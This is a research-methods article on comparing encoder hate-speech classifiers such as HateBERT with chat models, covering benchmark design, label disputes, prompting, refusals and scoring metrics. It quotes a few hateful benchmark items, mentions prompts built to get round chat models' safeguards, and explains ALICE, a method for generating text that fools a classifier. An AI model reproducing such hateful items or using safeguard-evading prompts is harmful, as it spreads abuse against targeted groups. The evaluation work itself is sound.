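Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) wanted more natural and varied cases for *GPT-HateCheck*, so they had GPT-3.5 write messages for 24 of the functionalities, leaving out the five about unusual spelling. They then used a second model to check whether each message had the intended properties, such as containing hate speech about the right group. This left 4,731 of 5,874 messages. One hateful example is a question about why women bother with careers when they should be looking for a husband.

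Jin and colleagues fine-tuned HateBERT on the OffensEval tweets and tested it on HateCheck and GPT-HateCheck. Its accuracy was lower on GPT-HateCheck for 10 of the 13 hateful functionalities, by about 30 percentage points for three of them, including hate phrased as a question. It was lower on HateCheck for 7 of the 11 harmless functionalities. Much of this pattern arises because HateBERT gave higher average scores to HateCheck's short templates than to GPT-HateCheck's fluent prose, for both hateful and harmless text. The average for harmless text was 0.63 on HateCheck and 0.36 on GPT-HateCheck. The same encoder can therefore appear to flag too much or too little, depending on the test set.

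A version of HateBERT fine-tuned on ToxiGen, which might be expected to catch more of the implicit hate, called most of GPT-HateCheck harmless. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, was 0.33, compared with 0.70 for the OffensEval version. A model that called everything harmless would score around 0.3. Jin and colleagues conclude that being able to identify implicit hate doesn't guarantee a good result on GPT-HateCheck.

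Another possible explanation is a misplaced threshold. Hartvigsen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ToxiGen improved HateBERT's AUC on three collections of human-written text, including a rise from 0.60 to 0.67 on the Implicit Hate Corpus. AUC is the chance that a random toxic text gets a higher score than a random harmless one, so unlike F1, it doesn't depend on a threshold. The fine-tuned model may have ranked the GPT-HateCheck cases reasonably well and still scored most of the hateful ones below the threshold.

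Fine-tuning on suitable examples can help. In *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a set of functional tests in Southeast Asian languages, fine-tuned models had F1 scores of 0.7 to 0.9 on implicit derogation and on replies that condemn hate. Models without fine-tuning often scored below 0.5.

Newer chat models are less likely to produce hateful test cases. In *HateBench*'s experiments, GPT-4 produced 312 hateful texts. When *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* repeated the procedure, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-OSS and GPT-5-nano produced none, even with prompts designed to get around their safeguards. A small Mistral model produced 1,253. Anyone generating cases today may have to use a weaker model, whose hateful messages may be less subtle.

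### Why harmless controls matter

The HateCheck results show that recall can be misleading on its own. BERT trained on the Davidson data flagged 71% of the implicitly derogatory statements, but it also flagged 79% of the neutral statements that named a group. It may well have been reacting to the group names, so its recall on implicit derogation is not evidence that it could recognize derogatory meaning.

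Older chat models failed on different controls. In *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, Llama 3 wrongly flagged only 8% of neutral statements about groups, but 94% of sentences that quoted hate to condemn it. Its error rate on implicit derogation was below 6%, since that wasn't among the twelve functionalities it got wrong most often. A test set with only hateful cases would have made Llama 3 look excellent because it would have missed these false positives.

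The most informative controls differ from the hostile cases in as little as possible. Here is a set of four, none of which contains an abusive word:

| | Hostile | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Group named | An islander family has moved in next door. Time to lock the shed. | An islander family has moved in next door. Time to put the kettle on. |
| Group not named | A family off the ferry has moved in next door. Time to lock the shed. | A family off the ferry has moved in next door. Time to put the kettle on. |

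The cases that a model flags then suggest what it is doing:

| Flagged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Both cases that name islanders | The group name acts as a cue |
| All four | Over-flagging |
| None | The model relies on abusive words, or misses the implication |
| Only the hostile case that names islanders | The model misses who "off the ferry" refers to |
| Both hostile cases and neither harmless one | Understanding, or a cue in "lock the shed" |

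A fifth case helps with the last row: "Foxes have moved in next door. Time to lock the shed." A model that flags this is probably reacting to the phrase about the shed. HateCheck includes test cases based on the same idea, with abuse directed at cauliflower.

One set of four proves little, because a model that flagged each case by coin flip would get all four right one time in sixteen, and a real model may handle mentions of sheds unusually. The same pattern across ten sets on different subjects would be much stronger evidence, though it still wouldn't show where a cue came from.

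It also helps to use test cases about several groups. HateCheck has 421 templates that are identical for all seven of its groups, and Wang and Song compared each model's answers across groups within each template. Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models' explanations often described the statement about women as personal dislike but the matching statement about another group as an attack on that group. Test cases about only women, or only Muslims, would have given different results for the same model.

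Matched cases are mainly useful for diagnosis. Wang and Song also scored pairs of related cases, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. The result was within 0.008 of the score expected from the models' accuracy on the separate cases. For models this accurate, a pair score adds almost nothing, and it is more useful to look at which case in a pair the model got wrong.

### Cases chosen because a model failed

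A hard test built from messages that an existing classifier missed is biased against that classifier. Suppose an encoder and a chat model each catch 70% of hostile messages, and their misses are unrelated. Among the messages the encoder missed, the encoder catches none and the chat model catches 70%, so the test makes the chat model look much better even though the two models are equally good.

Part of ToxiGen has a milder version of this problem. Hartvigsen and colleagues generated some statements with a method called ALICE, in which a classifier influences GPT-3's choice of words. The method scores each possible next word by

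0.5 × log p(word | text so far) + 0.5 × log p(wrong label | text including the word)

The first probability comes from GPT-3 and keeps the sentence fluent. The second comes from the classifier. The wrong label is "harmless" after a hostile prompt and "toxic" after a harmless one, so the method favours sentences that the classifier will misjudge.

The classifier was HateBERT fine-tuned on OffensEval. Hartvigsen and colleagues used ALICE to generate 14,174 statements, about 5% of the dataset, but ALICE statements make up 49% of the 8,960 that crowd workers rated. A researcher who uses this rated sample to avoid the noisy prompt labels will get a test in which about half the statements are adversarial to HateBERT.

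The effect on HateBERT is large. These are the AUC scores of HateBERT and of ToxDectRoBERTa, a classifier based on RoBERTa, on a separate set of statements with human ratings, before either model had trained on ToxiGen:

| Statements | HateBERT | ToxDectRoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Generated with ALICE | 0.44 | 0.59 |

HateBERT does better than ToxDectRoBERTa on ordinary statements but worse on the ALICE statements, where it scores below chance. Its score there is low partly because those statements were designed to fool it. ToxDectRoBERTa also does worse on the ALICE statements, so they may be harder in general, but its drop is much smaller.

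Some of these statements may also be less hostile, so a classifier that calls them harmless may be right. When Hartvigsen and colleagues gave both methods the same 62 hostile prompts, people judged 68% of the ordinary statements toxic but only 40% of those generated with ALICE. In the larger sample of rated statements, the ALICE ones were toxic slightly more often than the ordinary ones, but the two methods had used different prompts.

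Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, studied the problem more systematically with 18 models, nearly all encoders. They used each model in turn to filter easy cases out of four language tests, none of them about hate. Almost every model fell several places in the ranking when it was the filter. The choice of filter also changed the order of the other models, and stronger filters left more cases on which human annotators had disagreed, which made the results depend more on contentious labels. Using a different model as the filter would therefore not make the test fair.

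The effect of filtering on a model's score can be easy to overlook. ElSherief and colleagues removed tweets that HateSonar classified as offensive, and later reported that HateSonar had the lowest F1 of all the systems they tested on the corpus, but some of the tweets it would have caught had already been removed. Filtering can also favour a model. For an audit of moderation on Twitch, *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) kept only ToxiGen statements whose prompt label matched a RoBERTa classifier's confident prediction. This is a reasonable way to avoid bad labels when auditing Twitch's filters, but the same cases would give RoBERTa an unfair advantage in a comparison with a chat model.

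### Disputed labels

Annotators agree least about the most realistic cases. All three annotators gave the same label to 46% of the tweets in the Implicit Hate Corpus, 55% of a rated sample of ToxiGen, and 72% of the GPT-HateCheck messages that Jin and colleagues had people check. On HateCheck, at least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of cases, and Röttger and colleagues removed the rest. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the annotators answered different questions, but one would expect agreement to be higher when researchers design cases to be clear.

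Most datasets reduce these votes to a single label. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, counts 48 that use a majority vote. A majority of crowd workers can still be wrong, or at least disagree with specialists. When trained research assistants sorted the tweets that crowd workers had labelled implicit hate, they marked about 15% as not hateful.

Missing context causes some of the disagreement. ToxiGen's raters judged a message thanking "MGTOW" harmless, probably because they didn't recognise it as the name of a misogynistic movement. Annotators for the Implicit Hate Corpus saw only the text of each tweet, not the account that posted it. If a model flags a coded term that the annotators missed, its correct answer may be scored as an error.

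A model can also be marked wrong because it defines hate speech differently from the test. HateCheck counts "You make me sick" as harmless because it defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group. Wang and Song found that their four chat models all got the same cases wrong 9.5 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. These cases were mostly abuse of individuals, which the models counted as hate speech. A user who also wants to catch personal abuse would prefer the models' answers.

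Some labels are wrong. One GPT-HateCheck case is a call to eradicate heterosexuals. It is labeled "non-hate" because GPT-3.5 wrote it as an example of abuse against an unprotected group, but sexual orientation is a protected characteristic under HateCheck's own definition.

Correcting such mistakes can introduce a new bias. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025), two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain cases on which a new model disagreed with the labels. They judged 335 of those labels problematic, which is at least 17% of the 1,922 in the test sample. Because they reviewed only cases that counted against the model, correcting those labels could only raise its score, and any wrong labels that matched its answers would remain.

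In a small case set, a few disputed labels can determine the result. Suppose a chat model gets 32 of 40 cases right and an encoder gets 28, a lead of ten percentage points. Two of the cases that only the chat model got right have disputed labels. If both labels change, each model gets 30 right. If the models gave the same answer on a case, changing its label would change both scores equally. Disputed labels therefore affect the gap only where the models disagree, and such cases are likely to be common in a test chosen to show the difference between them.

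### Building a small case set

A moderator or researcher can build a usable set of about 40 cases in a few days. The order of the steps matters because most of the problems above arise when someone sees a model's answers too early.

1. Write down the definition. It should settle the predictable arguments: whether insults to one person count, whether a polite case for excluding a group counts, and how to treat quotations and jokes.

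2. Choose the hostile cases before running either model. If they come from real posts, draw them at random from everything that meets written criteria. Posts that someone remembers because a filter missed them can help in writing the definition, but they shouldn't be in the test. It is also worth searching for each post in the public datasets that the encoder may have trained on.

3. Pair the cases. Ten sets of four, like the one about the new neighbours, make 40. They should cover several groups and subjects, and include stereotypes, coded references, sarcasm and arguments for exclusion. Ten variations on locking the shed would mostly measure how a model handles sheds. A few extra controls, such as the foxes, can test whether a particular phrase is acting as a cue.

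4. Have at least three people label the cases independently, in random order, without seeing the intended labels or any model's answers. They should have the context that a moderator would have, and ideally one of them knows the groups and their coded nicknames well. A chat model is a poor substitute. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs*, GPT-5-mini matched human labels 86% to 88% of the time, which would mean about five wrong labels in 40. Most of its mistakes were harmless texts that it called hateful, so its labels would favour any model that over-flags in the same way.

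5. Record every vote and the reason for each disagreement. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, sorts disagreements into four kinds: a plain error, different answers that are both correct, a consequence of an earlier disagreement, and a dispute that none of these explains. For example, two people may disagree about whether the remark about the shed is hostile only because one of them didn't realise that "off the ferry" meant islanders. Adding a line of context could settle that, whereas a real dispute should stay on record with its votes.

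6. Fix the labels, and decide which cases count as disputed, before running the models. The results should then appear both with and without the disputed cases. If a label looks wrong once the answers are in, the labellers should review all 40 cases again without seeing which model the change would help.

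## Setting up both models for a fair comparison

A comparison of an encoder with a chat model can answer three different questions. A moderator choosing software wants to know which available product is better today. A team with a few thousand labelled posts wants to know which method makes better use of them. A researcher may want to know whether encoders, as an architecture, are better or worse at the task than the decoders that underlie chat models. Each question needs its own set-up:

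| Question | What to hold constant | What can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which available product is better today? | Test cases, the definition behind their labels, period of testing | Size, pretraining, training labels, prompt |
| Which method is better given the same labelled data? | Test cases, definition, labelled examples, effort spent on tuning | Size, pretraining, how each model uses the examples |
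| Which architecture is better, all else equal? | Test cases, definition, labelled examples, size, pretraining text, fine-tuning settings | Attention and training objective |

*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) is a good example of a product comparison. It names the exact public classifiers it ran, including five for English, and tests them alongside Perspective and a zero-shot GPT-5.1. These systems were trained on different data, which is fine here because a buyer can't change the training data. But we can't tell from the results why one product beats another.

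In *What's in a phrase?*, Im (2025) fine-tuned BERT on the Implicit Hate Corpus and compared it with Qwen2-7B, a chat model whose best prompt contained 24 labelled examples. To give both models the same labelled data, a researcher would have to fine-tune the chat model too. In *From Specialization to Generalization*, Edman, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) fine-tuned the chat model Qwen3 on roughly 650,000 examples from about 35 English datasets.

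The comparison of BERT and OPT by Proskurina and colleagues comes close to isolating the effect of architecture. Comparing the Ettin models comes closer because they also share their pretraining text.

Some experiments don't fit any of the three. *SarcasTraps* (2026), a test of sarcastic hate speech in Turkish, includes fine-tuned encoders and two zero-shot chat models, but it examines how each model's performance varies between conditions rather than ranking the models against each other. In *Moderating Harm*, Muminovic (2025) puts a published BERT score of 0.674 on HateXplain next to GPT-4.1's 0.863 on a new set of YouTube comments, and warns that this isn't a head-to-head comparison. The table labels both figures macro-F1, the average F1 over the classes, but 0.863 is GPT-4.1's F1 on harmful comments alone. Its macro-F1 would be about 0.91.

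### Which encoder, and does it have a trained final layer?

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, and a name like "HateBERT" can refer to several checkpoints. Caselli and colleagues published one as GroNLP/hateBERT on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It is the word-filling model, labeled "Fill-Mask" on its model card, so it has no trained final classification layer.

A pretrained encoder that hasn't been fine-tuned for classification will still run as a classifier. If a user loads it with the standard classification code in Hugging Face's Transformers library, the library fills the final layer with small random numbers and warns that the model needs training. Someone who overlooks the warning gets probabilities for two classes that look like any other classifier's output. The labels are arbitrary, but they may not split evenly. The encoder represents texts in a similar style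 with similar vectors, so a random layer may put nearly all of them in the same class.

In *SoftHateBench*, the GroNLP version of HateBERT flagged 25.0% of the hard hate and 0.0% of the soft hate, in all three sets of 4,745 soft texts. This odd result might be because the model wasn't fine-tuned on labelled hate speech. Su and colleagues say they used "official Hugging Face checkpoints without further fine-tuning" and describe all their encoders as already fine-tuned on such data, which doesn't match the GroNLP model card.

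An untrained final layer is only a possible explanation. Su and colleagues may have used one of the fine-tuned versions, and a classifier that relies on abusive words could also miss every soft text. The other two encoders did much worse on soft hate as well. Su and colleagues averaged three runs, and if each run had used a new random layer, many soft texts would probably have been flagged at least once. But with a fixed random seed, the library would have created the same layer every time.

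GroNLP's HateBERT may have scored low on hard hate partly because of how Su and colleagues chose those texts. They kept only posts that more than seven of eleven detectors had flagged. The eleven included the other two encoders but not HateBERT, so HateBERT is at a disadvantage on these posts.

Anyone planning a comparison can check for an untrained final layer in a few minutes by loading the classifier twice with different random seeds and running the same ten texts each time. If the layer is untrained, the scores will differ between the two runs; otherwise they will match.

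A trained final layer can still have labels that don't match the test. Su and colleagues' results list one of the other encoders as "HateBERT (IMSyPP)", although it is built on ordinary BERT, according to its model card. The card, IMSyPP's *Hate Speech Classifier for Social Media Content in English Language*, comes from a European research project on online hate and describes a model trained on 103,190 YouTube comments to sort text into "acceptable", "inappropriate", "offensive" and "violent". No class is called hateful, so a tester has to decide which ones count as a flag. If the model labels the argument about islander families and the school "inappropriate", whether it has caught the case depends on that decision.

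Perspective gives separate scores for toxicity, severe toxicity, identity attacks, insults, profanity and threats, and studies differ in which of these they use to identify hate speech. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a study of comments on German newspaper sites, counts a comment as hate speech if any of the scores passes the threshold, so a comment can be counted for swearing alone. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* uses only the identity attack score because it most closely matches the paper's definition of hate speech.

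Researchers who fine-tune their own encoder control the labels, but they must also choose other settings. Proskurina and colleagues weighted the training penalty to make up for unequal class sizes. If hateful texts are rare, this makes a model more likely to flag a text as hateful. The random seed also matters, because it affects the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. *SarcasTraps* used five seeds for each of four encoder configurations, which shows how much of a difference between configurations could be due to chance.

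### What to put in the prompt

A chat model's prompt should normally contain the definition that the labellers used, but adding it doesn't always improve the score. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* tested three small, now dated models on HateCheck with many different definitions. These are their F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and harmless classes:

| Model | No definition | HateCheck's definition | Best other definition |
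|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Flan-T5 XL | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Llama 3 beat Flan-T5 by almost 13 points with no definition in the prompt, but by less than one point with HateCheck's definition. Whether an encoder with a score of 80 would beat Llama 3 depends on which of these two prompts Llama 3 is given. The last column somewhat overstates performance, because it shows results for the best of many definitions, chosen using the same test cases.

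Adding specific clauses to the prompt can reduce the errors they target. When the prompt specified that attacks on someone's personality or opinions aren't hate speech, Mistral's error rate on harmless cases that resemble hate fell from 35% to 23%. A clause about irony, stereotypes and coded language reduced its error rate on a group of unusual hateful cases from 19% to 16%.

Other studies also found that the effect depends on the model. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism* (Patel, Mehta and Blackburn, 2025) tested eight open models on tweets that annotators had labelled using the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance's definition of antisemitism. Adding that definition to the prompt left most models' scores unchanged or slightly lower. Adding both the definition and its list of examples helped most models, but not Llama 3.1 8B or the larger Mistral. A prompt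 that walked the models through five steps, such as looking for sarcasm and checking whether the tweet's author was promoting antisemitism or reporting it, did better than the simpler prompts for every model.

*Leveraging the Potential of Prompt Engineering for Hate Speech Detection* (2025) tested the much older Llama 2 7B and found that defining hate speech in the prompt made almost no difference, while defining both hate speech and non-hate speech raised F1 by about 7% on average. The prompt mattered little when Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2024), in *Watch Your Language*, had GPT-3.5 apply the rules of Reddit communities. In the three communities where they varied the prompt, adding site-wide rules or asking for step-by-step thinking changed F1 by at most 0.02.

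These results make it hard to predict which prompt will work best, so it's reasonable to try several. The trials should use practice cases that are not in the test, because picking the prompt that scores best on the test gives the chat model an unfair advantage. Researchers should use the same practice cases to choose the encoder's settings, including the threshold.

Few-shot prompts, which include worked examples, don't reliably help. Im's best prompt had eight examples for each of three classes, but Edman and colleagues couldn't find a few-shot prompt that matched their zero-shot one, and 4 to 16 examples made little difference to Llama 2 7B. Any examples in a prompt should come from the training data or be new. If "Time to lock the shed" is a worked example, it shouldn't also be a test case.

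**Answer format.** Su and colleagues asked models for only a label. Patel and colleagues let models write freely before giving a label, because earlier research had found that strict formats can make answers worse. Edman and colleagues found that their models did much better when they answered with a letter such as "A" than with the full name of a class. Their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below chance on many tasks because it often answered yes-or-no questions with something else, so its low scores are weak evidence about whether it could recognise hate.

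**Reasoning.** Many current chat models can reason before answering, and users can often choose how much. Edman and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini only at its default "medium" setting, so their results don't show how it would perform with more or less reasoning. The token limit also matters. QwQ 32B, a reasoning model in Patel and colleagues' study, often ran past 2,048 tokens without reaching a label, mainly when the prompt included the long definition. A tester who sees only the missing labels could mistake this for an inability to apply the definition.

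### Refusals and unreadable answers

An encoder always returns a score, but a chat model may refuse to answer or reply "potentially". The provider's filter may also block a message before it reaches the model. In tests by Patel and colleagues, Gemma 3 12B returned no usable label for 15% of posts, averaged across their prompts. Three other models failed on 4% to 5%.

Researchers score refusals in different ways. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines images and text, leaves refusals out of its main results because most of the models it tested rarely refused. *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), which tests the model on hateful memes, counts every refusal on content grounds as a "hateful" label.

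How refusals are scored can decide which model wins. Suppose a test has 20 hostile and 20 harmless cases, and a chat model refuses six of the hostile ones and two of the harmless ones. Of the cases it answers, it flags 12 of 14 hostile ones and 2 of 18 harmless ones. An encoder answers all 40 and flags 15 hostile and 3 harmless cases.

| | Recall | False positive rate | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
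| Chat model, refusals left out | 12/14 = 86% | 2/18 = 11% | 28/32 = 88% |
| Chat model, refusals count as flags | 18/20 = 90% | 4/20 = 20% | 34/40 = 85% |
| Chat model, refusals count as not flagged | 12/20 = 60% | 2/20 = 10% | 30/40 = 75% |
| Encoder | 15/20 = 75% | 3/20 = 15% | 32/40 = 80% |

A product comparison should score refusals by what would happen to the post in practice. A refusal counts as a flag if the post would go to a human moderator, and as a miss if the post is hostile and the system would publish it. Treating refusals as a sign that the model detected hate is riskier, because models also refuse harmless text on sensitive subjects, such as replies that condemn hate.

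Leaving refusals out makes more sense for comparing how well the models judge messages, but the encoder's score should then cover the same 32 cases. Patel and colleagues removed every post on which any model had failed, which cut their set from 11,315 posts to 8,555. The share of antisemitic posts hardly changed, from 17% to 18%, but the removed posts could still have been harder than average.

Refusals can largely determine a score, even for recent models. *EnigmaForge* (2026) uses puzzles hidden in stories and has nothing to do with hate speech, but content filters still blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts. The model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 puzzles that got past the filters and that it answered. Counting the blocked attempts as failures would have given a very capable model a very low score.

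Automated searches for refusals can also miss some. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a search for typical phrases missed several responses because they used curly apostrophes and the search pattern used straight ones. With 40 cases, reading every answer that isn't a plain label is easy enough.

Another option is to force a model to choose from a list of allowed answers. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* did this with Mistral, which had often refused to answer. But the tool it used also set Mistral's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 0.7, while the other models ran at 0.95. Their scores therefore come from slightly different set-ups.

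### Model updates and repeated runs

A downloaded encoder stays the same until someone replaces the file, but a provider can change a hosted chat model while keeping its name. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) points out that providers may update or retire models without notice, which can make earlier results impossible to reproduce.

To measure how one update affected moderation, Kumar and colleagues ran the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 on the same comments from 95 Reddit communities, with the same prompts. Median recall fell from 63% to 40%, while median precision rose from 75% to 83%. An encoder with 50% recall on these comments would have missed more than the March version but less than the June version.

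The models are old, but updates still cause large changes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes how Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) measures whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things. Google's Gemini endpoints changed twice while researchers were designing that test, and in some categories the newest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro made such attempts about 50 percentage points less often than earlier ones. Neither study is about classifying hate speech, but making a model more cautious could easily change how often it flags or refuses a message.

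A provider may change a hosted chat model during a study, so it is best to use a dated version where one is offered, run all the cases within a short period, and save every answer. An open-weight chat model avoids this problem because researchers can keep a copy.

Even an unchanged model may answer the same question differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites earlier tests in which versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave inconsistent answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. On a set of 40 cases, that would be about one to three changed answers. Muminovic set the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness, and says that each comment will then always get the same answer. Hosted models can still vary slightly, however, because of how the provider's hardware groups and processes requests.

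Repeated runs show how large this variation is. The average score over several runs estimates how well the model would do with one answer per post. Patel and colleagues instead ran the model 30 times on each post and took the majority answer. This method is legitimate, but it requires 30 times as many answers and tests a different system from one that asks once.

### Cases the models may have seen before

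A model trained on the test cases may have memorized the answers. An encoder's training data is often public, so a tester can search it for those cases. For example, the version of HateBERT that Hartvigsen and colleagues fine-tuned on ToxiGen would have an advantage on statements from ToxiGen's training set. *Safe at the Margins* (2025) uses this classifier to score chat models' responses and, as a precaution, takes its test prompts only from the separate annotated test set.

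Because public datasets overlap, Edman and colleagues removed 25,147 duplicates, or 3.7% of their training data, by looking for matching texts. That method would miss a repost with one word changed. When merging their sources, Su and colleagues compared sentence vectors, which can also catch close paraphrases.

Even after duplicates are removed, a test can be familiar to a model that trained on other examples from the same dataset. Edman and colleagues retrained their chat model nine times, each time leaving out the training examples from one of their test datasets. Its average score on the test tasks fell from 70.3 to 56.4, compared with 50.4 without any fine-tuning. Most of the benefit of fine-tuning therefore came from learning each dataset's subjects and labelling habits. Scores that include this benefit are suitable if the system will work on similar posts, but they would be misleading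 about its performance on a new platform.

Outsiders can't search the training data of most chat models. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* suggests that Llama 3 may have been trained on HateCheck, because it scored best on it when given no definition of hate speech. This is weak evidence, since the model may have learned to recognize hate speech from other data, and the definitions may have interfered. But HateCheck has been public since 2020, so any recent chat model has quite likely been trained on it.

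New, unpublished cases are the best protection against testing a model on examples it has already seen. Researchers can also check for this exposure by running both models on a public set and on a new set written in the same way. If the encoder does equally well on both sets and the chat model does much worse on the new one, the chat model has probably seen the public set. If both models do worse on the new set, the new cases may just be harder.

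### What to report

Someone repeating the comparison would need:

- the question it was meant to answer, and the definition behind the test labels
- the encoder's exact checkpoint and revision, its training data, the meaning of each label, which labels count as a flag, and whether its final layer was trained
- any fine-tuning settings, including class weights and random seeds, and the threshold with the reason for choosing it
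- the chat model's full version name, the provider, and the dates of the first and last runs
- the complete prompt, with any definition and worked examples, plus the number of prompts tried and the cases used to choose between them
- the temperature, reasoning setting, token limit, and rule for turning an answer into a label
- the number of refusals, blocked messages and unreadable answers, given separately for hostile and harmless cases, and how they were scored
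- the number of runs, and whether the result is an average or a majority vote
- any known overlap between the test cases and either model's training data, and how the tester looked for it
- each model's raw answer to each case, so that others can rescore the results after the provider has retired the model

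## Scoring the outputs and allowing for how rare harm is

Because a model that flags everything has perfect recall, researchers usually combine recall with precision in a single number, F1. But two models can have the same F1 even if one mostly misses harmful texts and the other mostly flags harmless ones. F1 also depends on the base rate, the share of harmful cases among the texts being scored. This share is usually far lower on social media than in a test set.

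### F1 and macro-F1

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of harmful texts the model flags, FP the number of harmless texts it flags, and FN the number of harmful texts it misses. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall and stays close to the lower of the two, so a model with very low precision gets a low F1 even if its recall is perfect. On a balanced test, F1 only weakly penalizes flagging too much, because a model that flags everything has a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67.

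False positives and misses appear in the formula only as a sum, so F1 doesn't show how the errors divide between them, as Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, notes. Here are two invented models on 100 hostile and 100 harmless texts:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile texts flagged | 90 | 66 |
| Harmless texts flagged | 50 | 10 |
| Precision | 64% | 87% |
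| F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.69 | 0.78 |

Macro-F1 also counts how well a model recognises harmless texts:

macro-F1 = (F1 for harmful + F1 for harmless) / 2

The F1 for harmless texts uses the same formula with the classes swapped. It is 0.63 for model A and 0.80 for model B, so macro-F1 distinguishes the two models. But models that make opposite errors can also have the same macro-F1. On the same 200 texts, a model with 10 misses and 30 false positives scores 0.80, and so does one with 30 misses and 10 false positives.

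Near-ties like this occur in practice. Muminovic tested older versions of Gemini and Claude on 1,334 harmful and 3,746 harmless YouTube comments. Gemini had a precision of 0.767 and a recall of 0.875, for an F1 score of 0.82. Claude had a precision of 0.920 and a recall of 0.720, for an F1 score of 0.81. Yet Gemini wrongly flagged about 350 harmless comments and missed about 170 harmful ones, while Claude wrongly flagged about 80 and missed about 370.

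A second formula is also called macro-F1. It averages precision over the classes, averages recall over the classes, and takes the harmonic mean of the two averages. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, proved that this version is never lower than the first and can be up to 0.5 higher. The gap is largest when nearly all of a model's errors are of the same type. In one of their examples, a classifier gets only 200 of 10,200 texts right and scores 0.02 with the first formula but 0.50 with the second. The two formulas can also rank models differently. Opitz and Burst recommend the first, and researchers who report macro-F1 should state which one they used.

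F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare, because F1 changes with the base rate. If the invented test had 1,000 harmless texts instead of 100, and the models flagged the same shares of them, model A's F1 would fall from 0.75 to 0.26 and model B's to 0.50. Balanced accuracy, the average of recall on each class, would stay at 0.70 and 0.78. Opitz recommends considering it for this reason, among others. But balanced accuracy can't show how many false alarms a moderator would see, since that depends on the base rate.

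### A curve and a point

Models A and B could be the same encoder with two different thresholds. An encoder gives every text a score, so its user can choose how readily it flags:

| Threshold | Hostile texts flagged | Harmless texts flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40 | 2 | 40% | 95% |
| 0.7 | 66 | 10 | 66% | 87% |
| 0.5 | 80 | 26 | 80% | 75% |
| 0.2 | 90 | 50 | 90% | 64% |

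Plotting precision against recall for every possible threshold gives a precision-recall curve. A lower threshold can never reduce recall, but it usually reduces precision.

A chat model that answers only "hateful" or "safe" has one precision and one recall, which make a single point on the same graph. Suppose it flags 85 of the hostile texts and 26 of the harmless ones. At a threshold of 0.7, the encoder catches far fewer hostile texts but also raises fewer false alarms, so neither model is clearly better. At 0.5, both flag 26 harmless texts, but the chat model catches five more hostile ones, so it is better at that false positive rate. The encoder may still suit someone who needs fewer false alarms.

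### Comparing the models at the same false positive rate

The tester should set the encoder's threshold on data separate from the test cases, so that both models flag the same share of harmless texts. For example, the tester can run the chat model on 500 harmless practice texts. If it flags 130 of them, or 26%, the tester sets the threshold between the encoder's 130th and 131st highest scores on the same texts. The tester then runs both models on the test cases and compares their recall.

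This method needs only harmless practice texts, which are much easier to find than hostile ones, but they should resemble the harmless test cases. If the practice texts are ordinary posts about football and the weather while the harmless test cases all mention islanders, an encoder that reacts to group names will have a much higher false positive rate on the test than the tester intended. Even with similar texts, the rates will rarely match exactly, so the results should include both models' actual false positive rates on the test.

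Choosing the threshold that gives the best results on the test cases favours the encoder, just as choosing the prompt that way favours the chat model. Suppose a test has 20 hostile and 20 harmless cases, and an encoder's scores are random numbers. It would get 50% right on average with a threshold fixed in advance, but about 59% with the best threshold for those 40 cases.

A preset threshold avoids this problem. According to *Digital Guardians*, the recommended range for research with Perspective is 0.7 to 0.9, adjusted for the application. Using this range is a reasonable way to test the product as its makers suggest, but the resulting false positive rate may not be close to a chat model's.

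The other approach is to get scores from the chat model too. If the provider gives access to token probabilities, one possible score is

score = p("hateful") / (p("hateful") + p("safe"))

where each p is the probability of that answer. If "hateful" has a probability of 0.6 and "safe" has 0.3, the score is 0.67. Single-letter answers make this easier, because a longer label may consist of several tokens.

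If token probabilities aren't available, a tester can ask the model the same question repeatedly. *NaijaHate* (2024), a study of hate speech on Nigerian Twitter, asked GPT-3.5 about each tweet five times at temperature 1 and used the share of "hateful" answers as the score. Five answers allow only six scores, so many tweets will tie, and more repetitions cost more. The method would fail at temperature zero, where repeated answers about a tweet would nearly always be the same.

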